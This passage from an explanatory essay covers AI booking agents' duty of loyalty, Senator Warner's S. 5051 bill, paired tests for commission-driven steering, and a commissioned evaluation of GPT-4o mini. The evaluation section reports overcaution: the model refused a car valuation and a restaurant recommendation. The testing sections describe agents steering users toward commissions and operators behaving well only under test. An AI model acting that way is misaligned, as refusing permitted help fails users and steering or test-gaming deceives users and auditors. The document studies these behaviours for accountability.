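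In return for these duties, platforms with more than 50 million American customers would have to let registered agents act on the same terms as their users. A platform could refuse an agent that fails reasonable security standards, but it would have to report the refusal to the FTC, and the agent's provider could appeal. This would give many agents a right that *Amazon v. Perplexity* didn't. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill has agents enter through a separate interface and doesn't address those that work through the user's own browser, as Perplexity's does. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home would count as a provider and have to register with the FTC to use the interface.

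The FTC would enforce the duties and count each affected user as a separate violation. If the fine were $1,000 per user, an operator with a 2% chance of getting caught would face an expected fine of $20 for steering a user once, more than the $12 commission. Independent bodies could certify agents, and the FTC would presume that a certified agent complies unless someone shows otherwise. A certifier couldn't get most of its revenue from any one agent company or platform, but it could get all of it from the industry.

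In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) doubts that the technology is ready for these rules. An agent often has to infer what its user wants, and she argues that an honest mistake may be hard to tell from favouritism. An operator could defend the $205 booking by claiming that its agent inferred the traveller would like the courtyard. She also notes that the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* made the FTC less independent of the president, which matters when the agency decides who may register.

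The bill also doesn't settle who pays for honest mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than expected. If no commission influenced the choice, the agent may have been careless, but it wasn't disloyal.

Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051, the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). It went to the Senate's commerce committee and hasn't become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, so a supporter will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing AI bills that include consumer safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*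 (2026), which cites Reuters. The article doesn't indicate whether Warner's bill is among them.

### How to test whether an agent is loyal

A duty of loyalty would deter only operators already inclined to obey it if nobody could check whether they complied. The most direct test is to give an agent the same hotel-booking task repeatedly, with and without a commission. Because the request, rooms and prices stay the same, any consistent difference in how often the agent books each hotel must come from the commission.

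Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% this way takes nearly 1,600 bookings of each kind. Testers need fewer if they move the commission from one hotel to the other. If the agent books the first hotel 55% of the time when that hotel pays the commission and 45% when the other does, the gap is ten points instead of five, and about 390 bookings of each kind are enough.

These tests work only if the agent sees both rooms. To test its search too, testers could build a booking site and put the $180 room on the second page, or offer it only through a site that pays no commission. An agent might miss the room because it searches badly, so the tester again needs a comparison. Suppose the agent misses the room in 30% of runs when nobody pays a commission and in 50% when the more expensive hotel does. The extra 20 points measure disloyalty, since poor search accounts for the first 30.

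A log of rejected choices would show where the agent dropped the cheaper room. It should list every room the agent found, the step at which it dropped each one and any rule it applied. The agent's stated reasons deserve less weight because, as Goodman points out, developers can't yet produce reliable records of why an agent acted as it did. But an auditor can check the list of rooms against the booking site.

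An operator might also behave well only during tests. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected laboratory conditions and reduced emissions during the test. Loyalty tests should therefore look like ordinary bookings and come from ordinary accounts. Some tests would need the operator's cooperation, because only the operator can switch off its real commissions.

### What the Loyal Agents project has measured

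The *Loyal Agents* project plans an open, neutral service that would rate agents. It also plans to test their loyalty in simulated settings, with a language model as judge. It doesn't seem to have published ratings of any commercial agent yet.

The project's main published measurement is an evaluation it commissioned from Greenwood. Greenwood wrote a contract setting out an agent's duties and a file of one user's permissions, such as a limit of $200 per purchase. He put a version of both into the instructions of GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model. He then gave the model 40 consumer scenarios and seven business ones. Simple programs checked specific behaviour, such as whether the model asked for confirmation before buying, and GPT-4o judged each answer as a whole.

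The model passed all seven business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. It failed the other seven because it was too cautious. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that valuations were outside its authority. It also refused to recommend a restaurant because the user's file listed only Apple and Amazon as approved sellers. Strict instructions about loyalty can evidently make an agent less useful, at least with a weak model.

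The evaluation provides much less evidence about steering. Only two consumer scenarios and one business scenario tested a conflict of interest. The model passed all three, but a model that let commissions sway it half the time would pass all three one time in eight. The checking program also judged each answer by itself, whereas a paired test would compare it with what the model recommends when nobody offers a commission.

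Greenwood's results also illustrate several problems with using a model as judge:

- **Small changes in score can reverse a result.** The judge scored answers from 0 to 1. An answer about televisions passed with 0.5, while one about project management software failed with 0.4. Greenwood hasn't measured how much the judge's scores vary between repeated runs.
- **The judge may share the agent's blind spots.** OpenAI made both models, so they could overlook the same kinds of favouritism.
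- **The judge depends on someone's idea of the right answer.** One user asked for a credit report on a man called John Doe to give to a bank. The model refused on privacy grounds and failed, because the scenario expected it to write the report with care. Many people would side with the model.

The choice of judge matters too, as Maier and colleagues found in the flight experiments. Paired bookings avoid most of these problems because a program can check which room the agent booked. A model judge is more useful for questions such as whether an agent explained a commission clearly, and people should check a sample of its decisions.

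### The hotel booking under three arrangements

Suppose the law forbids the operator from letting commissions influence a booking, whether or not the traveller keeps their data in a personal store.

| | Personal store, no duty | Duty, no personal store | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator can learn from past trips | Only what the store releases | Everything it has collected | Only what the store releases |
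| Can it legally choose the $205 room for the commission? | Often, unless a contract or consumer law forbids it | No | No |
| Who holds records of the booking? | The traveller has a log of what the store released | The operator | Both |
| What could still go wrong? | Steering based on the request | Secret steering, or theft of the collected data | Secret steering, with less data to support it |

For this booking, an enforced duty would help more than a personal store. The agent needs to know the venue, the dates and the request for a quiet room, and those facts are enough to let it steer the traveller. An enforced duty would reduce the operator's incentive to steer. If nobody enforces the duty, the store could help more, because withholding the traveller's bank statements would remove one cue that makes models favour sponsors, even if the operator broke the law.

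A duty of loyalty and a user-held data store also protect against different people. A duty on the operator does little to stop a thief, or a hotel that lists invented awards on its page. A store limits what a thief can take from the operator, but it doesn't stop the agent from relying on the invented awards. The duty of care in Warner's draft might require an operator to guard against such tricks, which a duty of loyalty alone wouldn't.

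### What a user-held log could prove

The log in the traveller's store could show that the agent read the entry about a quiet room and the $250 limit just before it booked. The operator then couldn't claim it didn't know about them. Because the traveller holds the log, the operator couldn't delete it after a complaint.

But the store doesn't record the commission or the rooms the agent rejected. The operator's records might not list those rooms either. Warner's draft requires records of "actions taken on the user's behalf", and leaving a room off a list may not count as an action. Regulators could close this gap by requiring agents to save the full list of rooms in the user's store before booking. An operator could still save a false list, but it would have to do so before knowing which bookings anyone would investigate.

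A single log would rarely prove disloyalty, but a consumer group with logs from thousands of travellers could check whether the agent missed cheaper rooms more often when a rival hotel paid a commission. The group would need to know which hotels paid, and it could learn this through the first obligation in the Stanford proposal if operators had to disclose commissions for each hotel. It would also have to protect the logs, since they would show where its members travel and how much they are willing to pay.
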